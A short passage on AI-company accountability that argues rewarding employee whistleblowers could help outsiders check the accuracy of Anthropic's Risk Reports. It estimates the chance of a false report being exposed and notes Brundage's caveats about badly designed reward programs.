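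Rewarding employees for reporting misconduct could let outsiders partly check even hidden evidence. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives the unredacted version of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees. If the public version were false and each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. But employees influence each other and may have valuable shares to lose, so the actual chance could be much lower. A large enough reward would offset some of that loss, though Brundage warns that a badly designed program could encourage people to leak trade secrets or invent misconduct.
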